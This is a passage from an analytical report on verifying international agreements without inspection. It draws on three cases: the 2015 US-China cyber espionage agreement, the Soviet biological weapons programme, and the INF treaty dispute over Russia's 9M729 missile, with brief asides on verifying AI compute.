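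The monthly number of active compromises fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). China Watch Canada's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply* (2016), a repost of a press report, gives more than 60 for February 2013. These figures, together with the political events that FireEye lists, show why the company did not regard the agreement as a turning point.

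| Date | Event | Active compromises that month |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | Public report traces years of corporate theft to a Chinese army unit | More than 60 |
| April 2014 | | More than 70 |
| May 2014 | US indicts five Chinese army officers | |
| Mid-2014 | Decline begins | |
| April 2015 | Obama signs the sanctions order | |
| September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce the agreement | |
| December 2015 | Xi reorganises the army's cyber forces | |
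| May 2016 | | Fewer than five |

The decline had begun more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, which it thought Beijing might have arranged to avoid embarrassment.

Many people still took the figures as good news about the pact. *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (Reuters, in Fortune, 2016) reports that security executives and government advisers said China appeared to be abiding by its pledge. FireEye's own analyst, Will Glass, was more careful, telling FCW that the company was not claiming China was "packing up and going home", only that China was recalculating how to use cyber espionage.

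Seventy new compromises a month would have reached the total of 262 in less than four months, so the monthly figures must include intrusions that had begun earlier and were still going on. A fall can therefore reflect victims expelling old intruders as well as fewer new ones getting in. Analysts counting in June 2016 also could not include undiscovered intrusions, which were probably concentrated in the most recent months. One of the intruders on FireEye's list first entered an American software company in December 2012 and was back in its network in early 2016. On the other hand, FireEye sells protection against hackers, so it had little commercial reason to report a decline.

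Even a complete count of intrusions would not have shown how many breached the agreement. FireEye found 13 groups still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the summit, and it described ten cases or clusters of cases. In one, three groups entered the networks of four semiconductor firms, but FireEye saw no theft of data. In another, a group gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company, probably to send them out of the network. FireEye did not report seeing intellectual property leave the network in any of the ten, and it acknowledged that this type of data can serve military and economic ends equally well. An analyst would have to know who used the files afterwards to tell which purpose they served.

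### The accusations of 2018

In spring 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative published a report under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets Washington impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. The report claimed that China had violated the 2015 agreement, the first formal American finding of a breach, and helped prepare the way for tariffs on Chinese goods. Yet *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018) reported that in July the State Department was still "monitoring" China's commitment, apparently collecting evidence, and might seek further dialogue about it.

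The criminal charges followed on 20 December 2018, when prosecutors in New York accused two Chinese nationals, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, of belonging to a hacking group that security researchers call APT10. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* alleges that they acted in association with the Ministry of State Security's bureau in Tianjin, and that the group's intrusions went on for more than a decade, into 2018. According to the Bloomberg report in Fortune's *U.S. Accuses Chinese Nationals of Decade-Long Hacking Campaign* (2018), the victims included 45 American companies and government agencies, and firms in more than a dozen other countries.

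APT10 also broke into managed service providers, which run computer systems for other companies. One break-in can therefore open the networks of many clients. In *Joint Statement*, Pompeo and Nielsen (2018), the US secretaries of state and homeland security, said the hacking of these providers began in 2014 or earlier.

If the allegations are true, hackers working with a Chinese ministry kept stealing business information after Xi promised they would not. The figure of 45 victims covers more than a decade, so it does not show how many intrusions took place after September 2015. It also includes government agencies, which the promise did not protect.

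Beijing denied the charges the next day. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying accused Washington of "fabricating facts out of thin air" and demanded that it drop them, according to *US fabricated cyber espionage charges, Beijing says* (Zhou, 2018). According to Global Times, she said that the Chinese government had never stolen trade secrets or supported anyone who did, and that the United States itself had long carried out large-scale surveillance of foreign targets. The ministry had responded similarly in 2013 to the report about the army unit. These denials are weak evidence either way, because the government would have issued them whether or not it was guilty.

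### Why the intrusions fell, and whether they came back

Sanctions cannot have started the decline, because Obama did not create the power to impose them until April 2015. The indictment of the five army officers fits the dates much better. FireEye's count was above 70 in the month before the indictment and began to fall soon afterwards. According to the report that China Watch Canada reposted, US officials said in late 2015 that the Chinese military had scaled back its commercial spying after the charges. Publicity alone seems to have had less effect, since the count was no lower more than a year after the 2013 report exposed the army unit. The threat of sanctions may still explain why Xi agreed to the promise, and perhaps the further drop before his visit.

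Xi's reforms fit the dates almost as well. He took charge of a new central group on internet security in February 2014 and was already punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends. Army hackers who stole designs for a favoured company on the side would have had reason to stop. The largest reform put the army's cyber forces under a new Strategic Support Force, but it came on the last day of 2015, after most of the decline had probably happened. American prosecutors charged army officers in 2014 and associates of the civilian Ministry of State Security in 2018. This is consistent with commercial theft having moved from the army to the ministry, but two indictments are too few to establish that, and FireEye saw no coordinated change in how the groups worked.

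Chinese attacks may have declined less than FireEye's count suggests. The Washington Free Beacon's *State Department Report Says Chinese Cyber Attacks 'Ongoing'* describes a paper by the Overseas Security Advisory Council, a State Department body that advises American companies abroad. The council thought that FireEye might have lost track of more recent Chinese activity. FireEye's own cases partly support this. After a report exposed one group's favourite tool in late 2014, the group replaced many of its tools and added ways to avoid detection. Another group changed nothing for two years and kept breaking into chemical companies. The attacks on service providers are stronger evidence for the council's view because, according to the American account, they were already under way while FireEye's count was falling.

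The souring of trade relations may explain the timing of the American accusations better than the timing of China's hacking. The trade dispute gave American officials a reason to announce a breach, much as the missile defence debate did in the case of the Krasnoyarsk radar. It is also the usual explanation for China's return to hacking, because a government that expects tariffs whatever it does has less reason to keep a promise made to avoid sanctions. But by the American account APT10 never stopped, which does not fit this explanation.

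Chinese commercial cyber theft probably did fall after the agreement, though by less than FireEye's figures suggest, and American pressure and Chinese reforms probably both contributed. Whether it later returned is harder to establish. The evidence that it did is a trade report and an indictment, which can't be compared numerically with the monthly count by one company that shows the fall.

### Attribution as a substitute for inspection

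Without inspectors, Washington had to rely on attribution, which means identifying who carried out an intrusion from the traces it left. FireEye's analysts look at the tools a group uses, the hours it works, the language settings in its software and the victims it chooses. They say they never find a "smoking gun" but build their case from many small pieces of evidence. Hackers can plant some of these clues to frame someone else, although FireEye thinks human error usually exposes the deception.

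A government may have stronger evidence than it can publish. Akin Gump pointed out that Washington would not always want to document its proof, because doing so could compromise its intelligence. If American spies had read the messages of an official in Tianjin, for example, publishing them would end that access. The accuser may therefore prefer to make a weaker public case than its evidence allows. This differs from the problem in Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control, where inspection endangers the secrets of the inspected state.

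Much of the remaining evidence belongs to private companies, which were not parties to the agreement. FireEye could see what happened to its customers and admitted that its view varied by region. The count would miss any theft from a company that hired nobody to look for it. A court is also unlikely to settle the matter. Red Deer Express' *China calls US arrogant and selfish after hacking indictment* notes that the whereabouts of Zhu and Zhang were unclear and that China has no extradition treaty with the United States.

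Correctly identifying the hacker may not establish that the state was responsible. FireEye's 72 groups included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and perhaps criminals, and the company doubted that the government directed them all to the same degree. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025) shows how closely these categories can mix. The 12 defendants included two officers of the Ministry of Public Security and employees of i-Soon, a company that the department calls "ostensibly" private. When a contractor steals a design, the accuser has to show that the government knew.

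Each of these steps lowers the chance of proving a breach. In the earlier repeated game, cheating was not worthwhile if the other side had at least an 11% chance a year of catching it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that victims discover half of all thefts, that investigators can tie half of the discovered thefts to a government, and that they can show a commercial purpose in a fifth of those. The chance of proving any single theft is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5%. A government that steals 20 times a year still runs a 64% risk that at least one theft will be proved (1 − 0.95^20, if the cases are independent). If it steals only twice, the risk falls to about 10%, just below the threshold. Attribution therefore works better against mass theft than against a few well-chosen thefts, and a government under pressure can respond by stealing more selectively. FireEye concluded in 2016 that the Chinese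 threat had become "less voluminous but more focused".

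## The Soviet biological weapons programme and a treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has the same two weaknesses as the 2015 cyber agreement: whether an act is a breach depends on its purpose, and nobody has the right to inspect. The Soviet Union signed the convention, but its weapons programme violated it from the day it took effect in 1975 until at least March 1992. In 1989 a defector gave Britain and the United States strong evidence of the programme. The two governments complained to Mikhail Gorbachev in private, while they were also negotiating with him over German unification and arms treaties.

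### What the convention bans

Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, explains that Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text.

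A treaty member that suspects a breach has two options. Under Article V it can ask for consultations, which oblige the accused state to talk but not to open its laboratories. Under Article VI it can complain to the UN Security Council, and the complaint should include "all possible evidence", according to a background paper by the United Nations (2004). The Council may then start an investigation, but the Soviet Union, like the United States and Britain, could in practice veto an investigation of itself because it was a permanent member.

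Governments can also misuse these procedures. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia called a formal consultative meeting about American-funded laboratories there, then complained to the Security Council. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, treats the complaint as part of a disinformation campaign that had begun a decade earlier.

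### One laboratory, two uses

Vaccine makers and weapons makers may both grow dangerous bacteria in fermenters, which are heated tanks of nutrients, and both need sealed rooms and test animals. A scientist may spray plague into a closed chamber to learn how to protect soldiers against it or how to spread it. Some equipment is more suspicious, such as production plants hardened against attack, chambers built to contain explosions, or machines for filling small bombs, but the owner can still offer an innocent explanation. At one institute in Leningrad, Soviet hosts told Western visitors that their sealed milling machines were for grinding salt.

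The Soviet Union created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, in 1973 to exploit this ambiguity. Slides by the historian Milton Leitenberg, published by CISSM (2019), describe three levels of explanation. Local people were told that an institute did civilian work, which was true of about 15% of it. Staff with more access were told that the work was for defence against germ attack, and only those with a special clearance were officially told that it was for weapons. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 employees, 30 people had that clearance. An inspector could have interviewed thousands of employees without finding one who was authorised to know the truth. Similarly, most of the staff at an ordinary data centre could fail to notice a forbidden training run. However, the head of Biopreparat's research council thought everyone must have guessed what the work was for.

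### The expansion and the deaths at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of the programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the convention. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the decision partly to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind in genetics, and Ovchinnikov apparently thought the leadership would fund weapons research even though it would not fund medical research. The new programme used genetic engineering to make germs that could resist antibiotics or defeat vaccines.

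Distrust also played a part. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, but KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued in secret. According to Leitenberg's slides, American counter-intelligence officers had encouraged this belief by telling Moscow the same thing through double agents until mid-1971. Leitenberg calls the operation "inconceivably stupid", though he has found no mention of it in the available Politburo papers, so it may have had no effect on the decision.

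In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, by Leitenberg's count. Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the convention and destroying détente, using the agreement's value as an argument against asking whether the Soviet Union had broken it.

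### The private approach to Gorbachev

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989. (Zilinskas gives March, but the other detailed accounts agree on the autumn.) David Kelly, a British weapons inspector who took part in the later visits to Soviet sites, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that the British and American governments already had an impressive catalogue of intelligence by the mid-1980s, and that Pasechnik made it credible enough to reach their leaders.

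President Bush did not mention the subject when he met Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December, according to Hoffman's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), which publishes internal Soviet papers. The British needed several months to question Pasechnik, so Bush may have kept silent out of caution about the evidence as well as for diplomatic reasons.

The Soviet papers show that some officials in Moscow wanted a little more openness before the West protested. On 5 January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information with Washington and saying that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict every earlier Soviet denial, and the ministry gave way within a week. The diplomats had no Western pressure to point to, and it is impossible to know whether it would have helped them.

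The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990, more than six months after the defection. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a memo in which he admitted that the programme existed but described it misleadingly. On 17 May, Secretary of State James Baker gave the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a short paper about the programme. Shevardnadze said he did not think the allegation could be true but would check.

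Bush raised the matter with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June. Gorbachev denied that the Soviet Union had biological weapons and added that he had heard the Americans had some. If the Soviet record is accurate, Bush answered ambiguously. In late July, officials met twice in Zaikov's office to write Shevardnadze's reply to Baker, which included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

Both Western governments had many other matters to discuss. The National Security Archive's *Washington/Camp David Summit 30 Years Ago* (2020) lists German unification, the Soviet economic crisis and the standoff with the Baltic republics among the subjects of the June summit. Margaret Thatcher flew to Moscow a few days later. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's catalogue of her papers, *Soviet Union (Prime Minister's visit to the Soviet Union, June 1990)* (2016), lists biological weapons sixth among the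 topics of her main briefing, after Lithuania and Germany and before Western aid.

Leitenberg attributes the secrecy to London and Washington not wanting to weaken Gorbachev, who was losing control of the republics and the economy and was turning to the army and the KGB for support. Kelly agrees that the political turmoil limited how hard they could press. The British documents that might confirm this are still secret. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union (UK/Soviet relations)*, the government has withheld its file on relations with Moscow for April and May 1990, the weeks around the protest, and will reconsider it in 2027. The Soviet veto also made a formal complaint unattractive, so the real alternative to private pressure was to publish the new evidence. In unclassified reports to Congress since 1984, Washington had accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive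 programme, but at that time it had no defector from inside the programme to support the charge.

### What secrecy gained and lost

Germany united in October 1990, a treaty limiting conventional forces followed in November, and one limiting long-range nuclear weapons followed in July 1991. Publishing Pasechnik's evidence might not have prevented any of these, but it would have given opponents in both capitals a strong argument against the treaties. Gorbachev also agreed to let British and American experts visit Biopreparat sites, and they arrived in January 1991. Kelly thinks such an investigation would have been inconceivable earlier.

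The visits came eight months after the protest. Negotiators spent much of that time discussing the choice of sites, the size of the teams and vaccinations. The delay gave the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare cover stories. Advanced weapons research continued throughout. In its official declarations to the convention's other members, the Soviet government kept saying that it had only a defensive programme. The British and American governments did not publish the defector's evidence that this was false.

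The private protests mostly produced denials, but the prospect of inspections under a different treaty had already had some effect. By November 1986 the Politburo was setting a timetable to destroy Soviet biological stockpiles and weapon-filling lines, because it expected foreign inspectors to arrive under the planned ban on chemical weapons. The military obtained repeated extensions, but according to Leitenberg it destroyed the stockpiles and removed the filling machines between 1989 and 1991.

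### The trilateral visits, 1991 to 1994

Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted the Soviet violation in 1992, and on 11 April he ordered the programme to end. In August, Britain and the United States protested again, after another defector reported that work was continuing at Pasechnik's old institute. Officials from the three countries met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September and issued a joint statement on the 14th.

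In its joint statement with the US and UK, Russia confirmed that it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30%. It agreed to admit visitors to any non-military biological site at any time. But the offensive programme had belonged to the Ministry of Defence, and for military sites the three governments agreed only that working groups would "consider" inspections (Los Angeles Times, 1992). They set no deadline for opening those sites and no penalty for refusing.

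The visits had begun before the agreement, and from the start each side inspected the other.

| Date | Visitors | Sites | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | American and British | Four Biopreparat institutes | Hosts blocked access to plague laboratories and gave conflicting accounts of smallpox research |
| December 1991 | Soviet | Four sites in the United States | Visitors saw remains of the programme that ended in 1969 and claimed it was mothballed |
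| October 1993 and January 1994 | American and British | Pokrov, Berdsk, Omutninsk and Obolensk | Three of the four showed signs of weapons work since 1975 |
| February and March 1994 | Russian | Three sites in the United States, one in Britain | Visitors found a derelict plant from the 1940s and no banned work at the British site |

The Western teams found plenty of evidence, including large production plants in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines, but they had more trouble getting candid answers. Yeltsin had ordered an inquiry into Pasechnik's institute, but when it met in November 1992, the British and American observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry concluded that nothing improper was going on.

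Russian officials also used the rules to limit what visitors saw. Each round of visits covered four sites, and at Berdsk and Omutninsk the suspect plant shared its location with other organisations of concern. The officials defined a site by its legal owner, so they would open the neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up another site on the list.

Reciprocity caused the most lasting damage. It made the visits easier for Moscow to accept, but it put the two accusing governments under the same suspicion as the one that had broken the convention. Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which feared for its trade secrets and admitted the Russians only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. From the end of 1993, Russian negotiators insisted on agreed rules and definitions before any military site could open, and demanded access to American military medical laboratories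 overseas. By 1996 Yeltsin had told President Clinton to stop raising the subject, and Western inspectors never got into the military sites.

American and British officials remained patient after Gorbachev lost power because they worried about weakening Yeltsin too. Until 1995, US compliance reports suggested that Yeltsin wanted to end the programme but faced resistance. The secrecy also continued. In January 1993 a British minister told Parliament that his government had no plans to publish its exchanges with Moscow, according to Hansard (1993), the official record. That month The Spectator (1993) became the first British publication to name Pasechnik.

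Russia has never provided a full account of the Soviet programme, so later inspectors would have no reliable baseline for comparison. Yeltsin's admission did not bind his successors. Zilinskas writes that after Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials went back to claiming that the programme had been purely defensive.

### The American rejection of inspections

The convention's members looked for a general remedy during the same years. In 1992 and 1993, an expert group called VEREX studied how to tell whether a country held more germs than peaceful purposes could justify. In 1995, governments began to negotiate a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) write in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that Washington's criticisms were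 well known, but few governments expected it to reject the negotiations as well.

American officials argued that the protocol was too weak to catch a determined cheat but intrusive enough to expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they thought it met neither the transparency requirement nor the security requirement. The trilateral visits gave both complaints some support. Even with a defector's information about where to look, inspectors had failed to make Russia explain itself, and the visits to Pfizer had alarmed the American drug industry.

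But the first complaint sets too high a standard. The Politburo started planning to destroy its stockpiles years before any inspectors arrived, because it expected them to come. And some of the work the United States wanted to protect was open to question. In September 2001 the New York Times described secret American biodefence projects that came close to the limits of the convention. Diplomats told Rissanen that Washington had left this work out of its annual declarations (*Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, 2002). Inspections might have exposed sensitive research, but they would also have given the United States a way to show that the research was defensive.

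The American alternative relied largely on consent. Governments would resolve suspicions by mutual agreement. The UN Secretary-General could send experts to investigate a suspicious disease outbreak, but not a suspicious laboratory. The accused government would keep control of the area under investigation, which at Sverdlovsk would have left Soviet officials in charge of the evidence.

On 7 December 2001, less than two hours before a conference to review the convention was due to end, the American delegation proposed terminating the mandate for the protocol talks. The president of the conference, Tibor Tóth, adjourned the meeting for almost a year when its final declaration was, in his words, "95 percent ready".

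### The talks in 2026

Verification did not return to the agenda until 2022, when the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group was due to adopt its report in December 2025, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), but governments were still arguing over the text in August 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that, by the secretariat's count, 93.5% of the text was by then agreed or close to agreement, though the 2001 conference had shown that a small amount of remaining disagreement can block an entire agreement.

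The group has five working days left, in December 2026, before its mandate expires. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". The treaty's members will hold their next review conference in 2027. The most advanced proposals would create one body to review scientific developments and another to promote international cooperation. Delegates have been negotiating what future discussions of verification should cover, so even a complete agreement in December would not introduce laboratory inspections.

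## The INF missile treaty: strict inspections and a late accusation

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union the inspection rights that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on 8 December 1987, and for 13 years inspectors from each country visited the other's missile sites. The visits ended in 2001, although the treaty's missile ban had no end date. In 2008 Russia began testing a cruise missile that, according to the United States, the treaty forbade. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and made it public in 2014.

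### How the inspections worked

The treaty banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but allowed missiles on ships and aircraft. Earlier US-Soviet nuclear treaties had relied almost entirely on national technical means, a state's own satellites and remote sensors. These were still the foundation of monitoring under the INF Treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, but each side now also had inspectors on the ground.

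The two governments began by exchanging data on their missiles, launchers and sites. In 1988 each sent teams to confirm the size and location of the other's forces, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. These baseline inspections gave later inspectors verified numbers to compare their findings against. A declaration of AI chips would also need a verified baseline.

Each side then destroyed its missiles while the other's inspectors watched. By 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 and the United States 846, or 2,692 in all. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, which carried three warheads each. Both governments could keep the warheads and guidance systems for other weapons. When either government reported that a site no longer held anything the treaty covered, the other's inspectors made a closeout visit to check.

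Short-notice visits were meant to catch any missiles returned to a site. Inspectors could make up to 20 visits a year, but only to sites designated in the treaty. If either side had hidden missiles in an ordinary warehouse, the other would have had to find them with satellites or spies.

Each country kept inspectors permanently at one of the other's missile assembly plants. Americans lived outside the factory gate at Votkinsk, in the western Urals, and Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk still made long-range missiles, which the treaty allowed, so the Americans had to check that nothing leaving the plant was a banned missile. Many of the Soviet staff were young women fresh from language degrees, and the Americans' long stay led to at least half a dozen marriages, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

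The negotiators also defined their terms carefully. If one missile of a type had intermediate range, the treaty banned every missile of that type, and it applied the same rule to launchers. A cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out, however far it flew in a particular test. An exception that became important later allowed a government to test a sea- or air-launched missile on land at any range if it used a fixed launcher built only for testing.

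The right to inspect ended in May 2001, ten years after the destruction was complete. This was reasonable for the missiles that the two sides had listed in 1987, which were all gone, but less so for missiles not yet designed. The treaty still banned those, and each side now had only satellites and other intelligence to check for them.

Inspectors might have missed the Russian missile even if the visits had continued. The Novator design bureau, not the plant at Votkinsk, developed it, and inspectors cannot tell a missile's range by looking at it. But Russian planners would at least have had to account for regular visits to their bases.

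### The 9M729

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a US statement from November 2018, explains how Russia disguised its new missile, the 9M729, with two sets of tests at the same site. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile intended for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test looked legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a ground-launched missile of forbidden range. To establish a breach, American analysts had to show that the same missile had flown in both sets of tests.

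The table sets Russia's progress beside the American response, using dates from Coats and the Congressional Research Service.

| Date | The missile | The American response |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Development probably begins | |
| 2008 | Flight tests begin | |
| Late 2011 | | Officials brief members of Congress |
| May 2013 | | Officials raise the matter privately with Moscow |
| January 2014 | | Officials brief NATO allies |
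| July 2014 | | The State Department publishes its finding |
| 2015 | Test programme complete | |
| November 2016 | | The treaty's commission meets, without progress |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile | |
| October 2018 | | President Trump announces withdrawal |
| 2 February 2019 | | Washington suspends the treaty and gives six months' notice |
| 2 August 2019 | | Withdrawal takes effect |

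### Why Washington waited

The official explanation for the delay is that the evidence came slowly. Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2015 that the United States had seen the tests begin in 2008 but learned only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched. Until then, it could have been a missile for ships or aircraft, which the treaty allowed. The way Russia ran the tests makes this explanation believable, but it accounts for the delay up to 2011 better than for the delay afterward. By late 2011 the administration had concluded that the tests violated the treaty, yet it did not confront Moscow for about another 18 months.

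In February 2014 Senators Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte asked whether the administration had kept quiet about Russia's suspected violation to protect New START, the 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, while the Senate debated it. The Senate approved New START in December 2010, so that vote cannot explain the silence in 2012, though hope for further arms control with Moscow might. If concern for New START did play a part, the delay had a benefit, because the treaty let American inspectors into Russian nuclear bases for nine years.

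A third possible reason for the delay is that the United States wanted to protect its intelligence sources. Coats said that for five years Russia had answered each complaint by demanding more information, to work out how the United States had detected the violation, but he did not give this as a reason for waiting. American officials also gave Moscow details in private, including the coordinates of the tests and the names of companies that built the missile. The need for secrecy therefore better explains why the public accusation was vague than why it came late.

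The 2014 finding did not identify the missile or include evidence, so outside experts argued over which missile was involved, and Russia could complain that the charge lacked details. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reports that Christopher Ford, an American official, named it as the 9M729 in a speech on 29 November 2017. Russia did not acknowledge the missile's existence until after the speech. By then it had been deployed for almost a year, and a government can more easily cancel a missile in testing than give up one that its army already has.

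### Russia's denial and its counter-accusations

After Russia admitted that the missile existed, it denied that the missile could fly far enough to break the treaty. In November 2018, deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov described it as an upgrade of a permitted short-range weapon. He said Russia had tested it at maximum range in September 2017 and it had flown less than 480 kilometres. According to Coats, the Russians would not answer questions about the longer flights from the fixed launcher. Washington described those flights but did not publish its data on them, so outsiders had to decide which government to believe.

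Russia also accused the United States of three violations. It objected to the target missiles used in American missile-defence tests, some of which flew about 1,000 kilometres. Washington replied that these were research rockets and that the treaty covered only missiles that delivered weapons. Russia also objected to armed drones because, like missiles, they deliver weapons without a pilot. Its third complaint was that the Mk-41, a naval launcher that the United States had installed on land in Romania to fire defensive interceptors, could also fire cruise missiles. The Pentagon, which was judging its own side's conduct, reviewed all three programmes and found no breach.

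An exchange of inspections might have helped with the launcher. At a meeting in Geneva on 15 January 2019, according to press reports, Russian diplomats offered to display the 9M729 if the United States would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. Andrea Thompson, the State Department official in charge of arms control, said that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile flew. That was true of the display Russia held eight days later, when it showed foreign military attachés a canister. Inspectors who could weigh the missile and measure its fuel tank would have learned more, though Russia does not appear to have offered that.

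### Krasnoyarsk and the uses of publicity

Washington went public much sooner in the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. In August 1983 the conservative Heritage Foundation complained in *Soviet SALT Cheating* that the administration had been "strangely silent" about satellite photographs of the site. By January 1984 Reagan had sent Congress a report on Soviet violations.

The evidence was also much easier to judge. The radar was 30 storeys high, and its position deep inland, facing the wrong way, was itself the breach. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, notes in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that prominent American supporters of arms control, including Robert McNamara, publicly rejected the Soviet claim that the radar was for tracking objects in space, so Moscow could not dismiss the charge as the work of hardliners. Citing two former Soviet officials, Krepon writes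 that the Soviets chose the site because building at a legal one near Norilsk, in the Arctic, would have been far more expensive.

Moscow still took almost six years to confess. By December 1986 Soviet officials were admitting the breach in internal papers, but their diplomats kept repeating their earlier explanation. In July 1988 the Soviet Union offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the missile-defence treaty for another nine or ten years (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*). The next month its negotiator, Viktor Karpov, conceded over a private lunch that the radar was in the wrong place (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*). The United States then declared that new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone (*Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*).

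Gorbachev gave way in September 1989 and promised President Bush that he would remove the radar without conditions. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly called the radar "a clear violation" on 23 October. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that demolition had begun by May 1990.

Publicity alone did not produce this result, and for a time it may have hardened the Soviet position. One ambassador said the radar had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to get an admission and the Soviets equally determined to refuse one (*Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*). A change in Soviet politics seems the more obvious cause. Shevardnadze admitted at the same time that the invasion of Afghanistan had been a mistake, and The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* treated the two confessions as part of the same shift.

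But the new politics did not make Moscow honest about everything. Less than a year after Shevardnadze admitted the radar violation, he denied in a reply to James Baker that the Soviet Union had biological weapons. Washington had publicly accused Moscow of both violations, but in the radar case anyone could judge the evidence, and Washington had set consequences for continued denial. Shevardnadze defended the decision to dismantle the radar by saying that it opened the way to a strategic arms agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). The radar was also worth less to the Soviet military than the biological weapons programme, which it had spent two decades building.

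Publicity probably had its most important effect in Washington. After Reagan had accused Moscow in front of Congress, neither he nor Bush could easily sign a new treaty while ignoring the radar. Asia Times credits steady pressure from both administrations for the Soviet admission. That pressure worked on a Soviet government that badly wanted the next agreement.

In 2014, Russia did not want anything comparable. In 2007, its defence minister had told his American counterpart that Moscow would like to leave the INF Treaty, because neighbours such as China, Pakistan and Iran could have intermediate-range missiles and Russia could not. Krepon suspects that Russian generals had resented the treaty since Gorbachev agreed to it and wanted their missiles back, though he calls this speculation.

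### Withdrawal as a penalty

Iklé's question of what follows detection had no good answer in the INF case. The treaty offered little beyond complaints to a joint commission and the right to leave on six months' notice. The Obama administration studied military and economic responses. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced economic measures against the missile's makers and began research on an American equivalent, which the treaty allowed as long as the missile wasn't tested. The administration promised to stop both if Russia complied. Ten months later Trump announced that the United States would withdraw, and in December 2018 his government formally declared Russia in material breach.

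Withdrawal freed Russia as well as the United States. Coats believed that Moscow had wanted to keep the Americans bound by the treaty while Russia quietly built missiles. If he was right, Russia lost part of that benefit when the treaty ended, but it could now deploy the missiles without having to deny anything. The threat of a new American force in Europe might have hurt Russia more, but NATO had said in June 2019 that it had no intention of deploying new land-based nuclear missiles there.

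Trump also cited a reason for leaving that was unrelated to Russia's conduct. China had never joined the treaty and was building the missiles it banned. A state that expects the penalty whether or not it complies has little reason to comply, as with the tariffs on China. Trump's readiness to leave also let Russia put some of the blame for the treaty's end on the United States.

### What remains of US-Russian inspection in 2026

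No treaty now gives American or Russian inspectors access to the other country's nuclear forces. New START, the last to do so, expired on 5 February 2026. Its inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine. The treaty's limits on warheads remained for nearly six years without on-site inspections, as the INF ban had after 2001.

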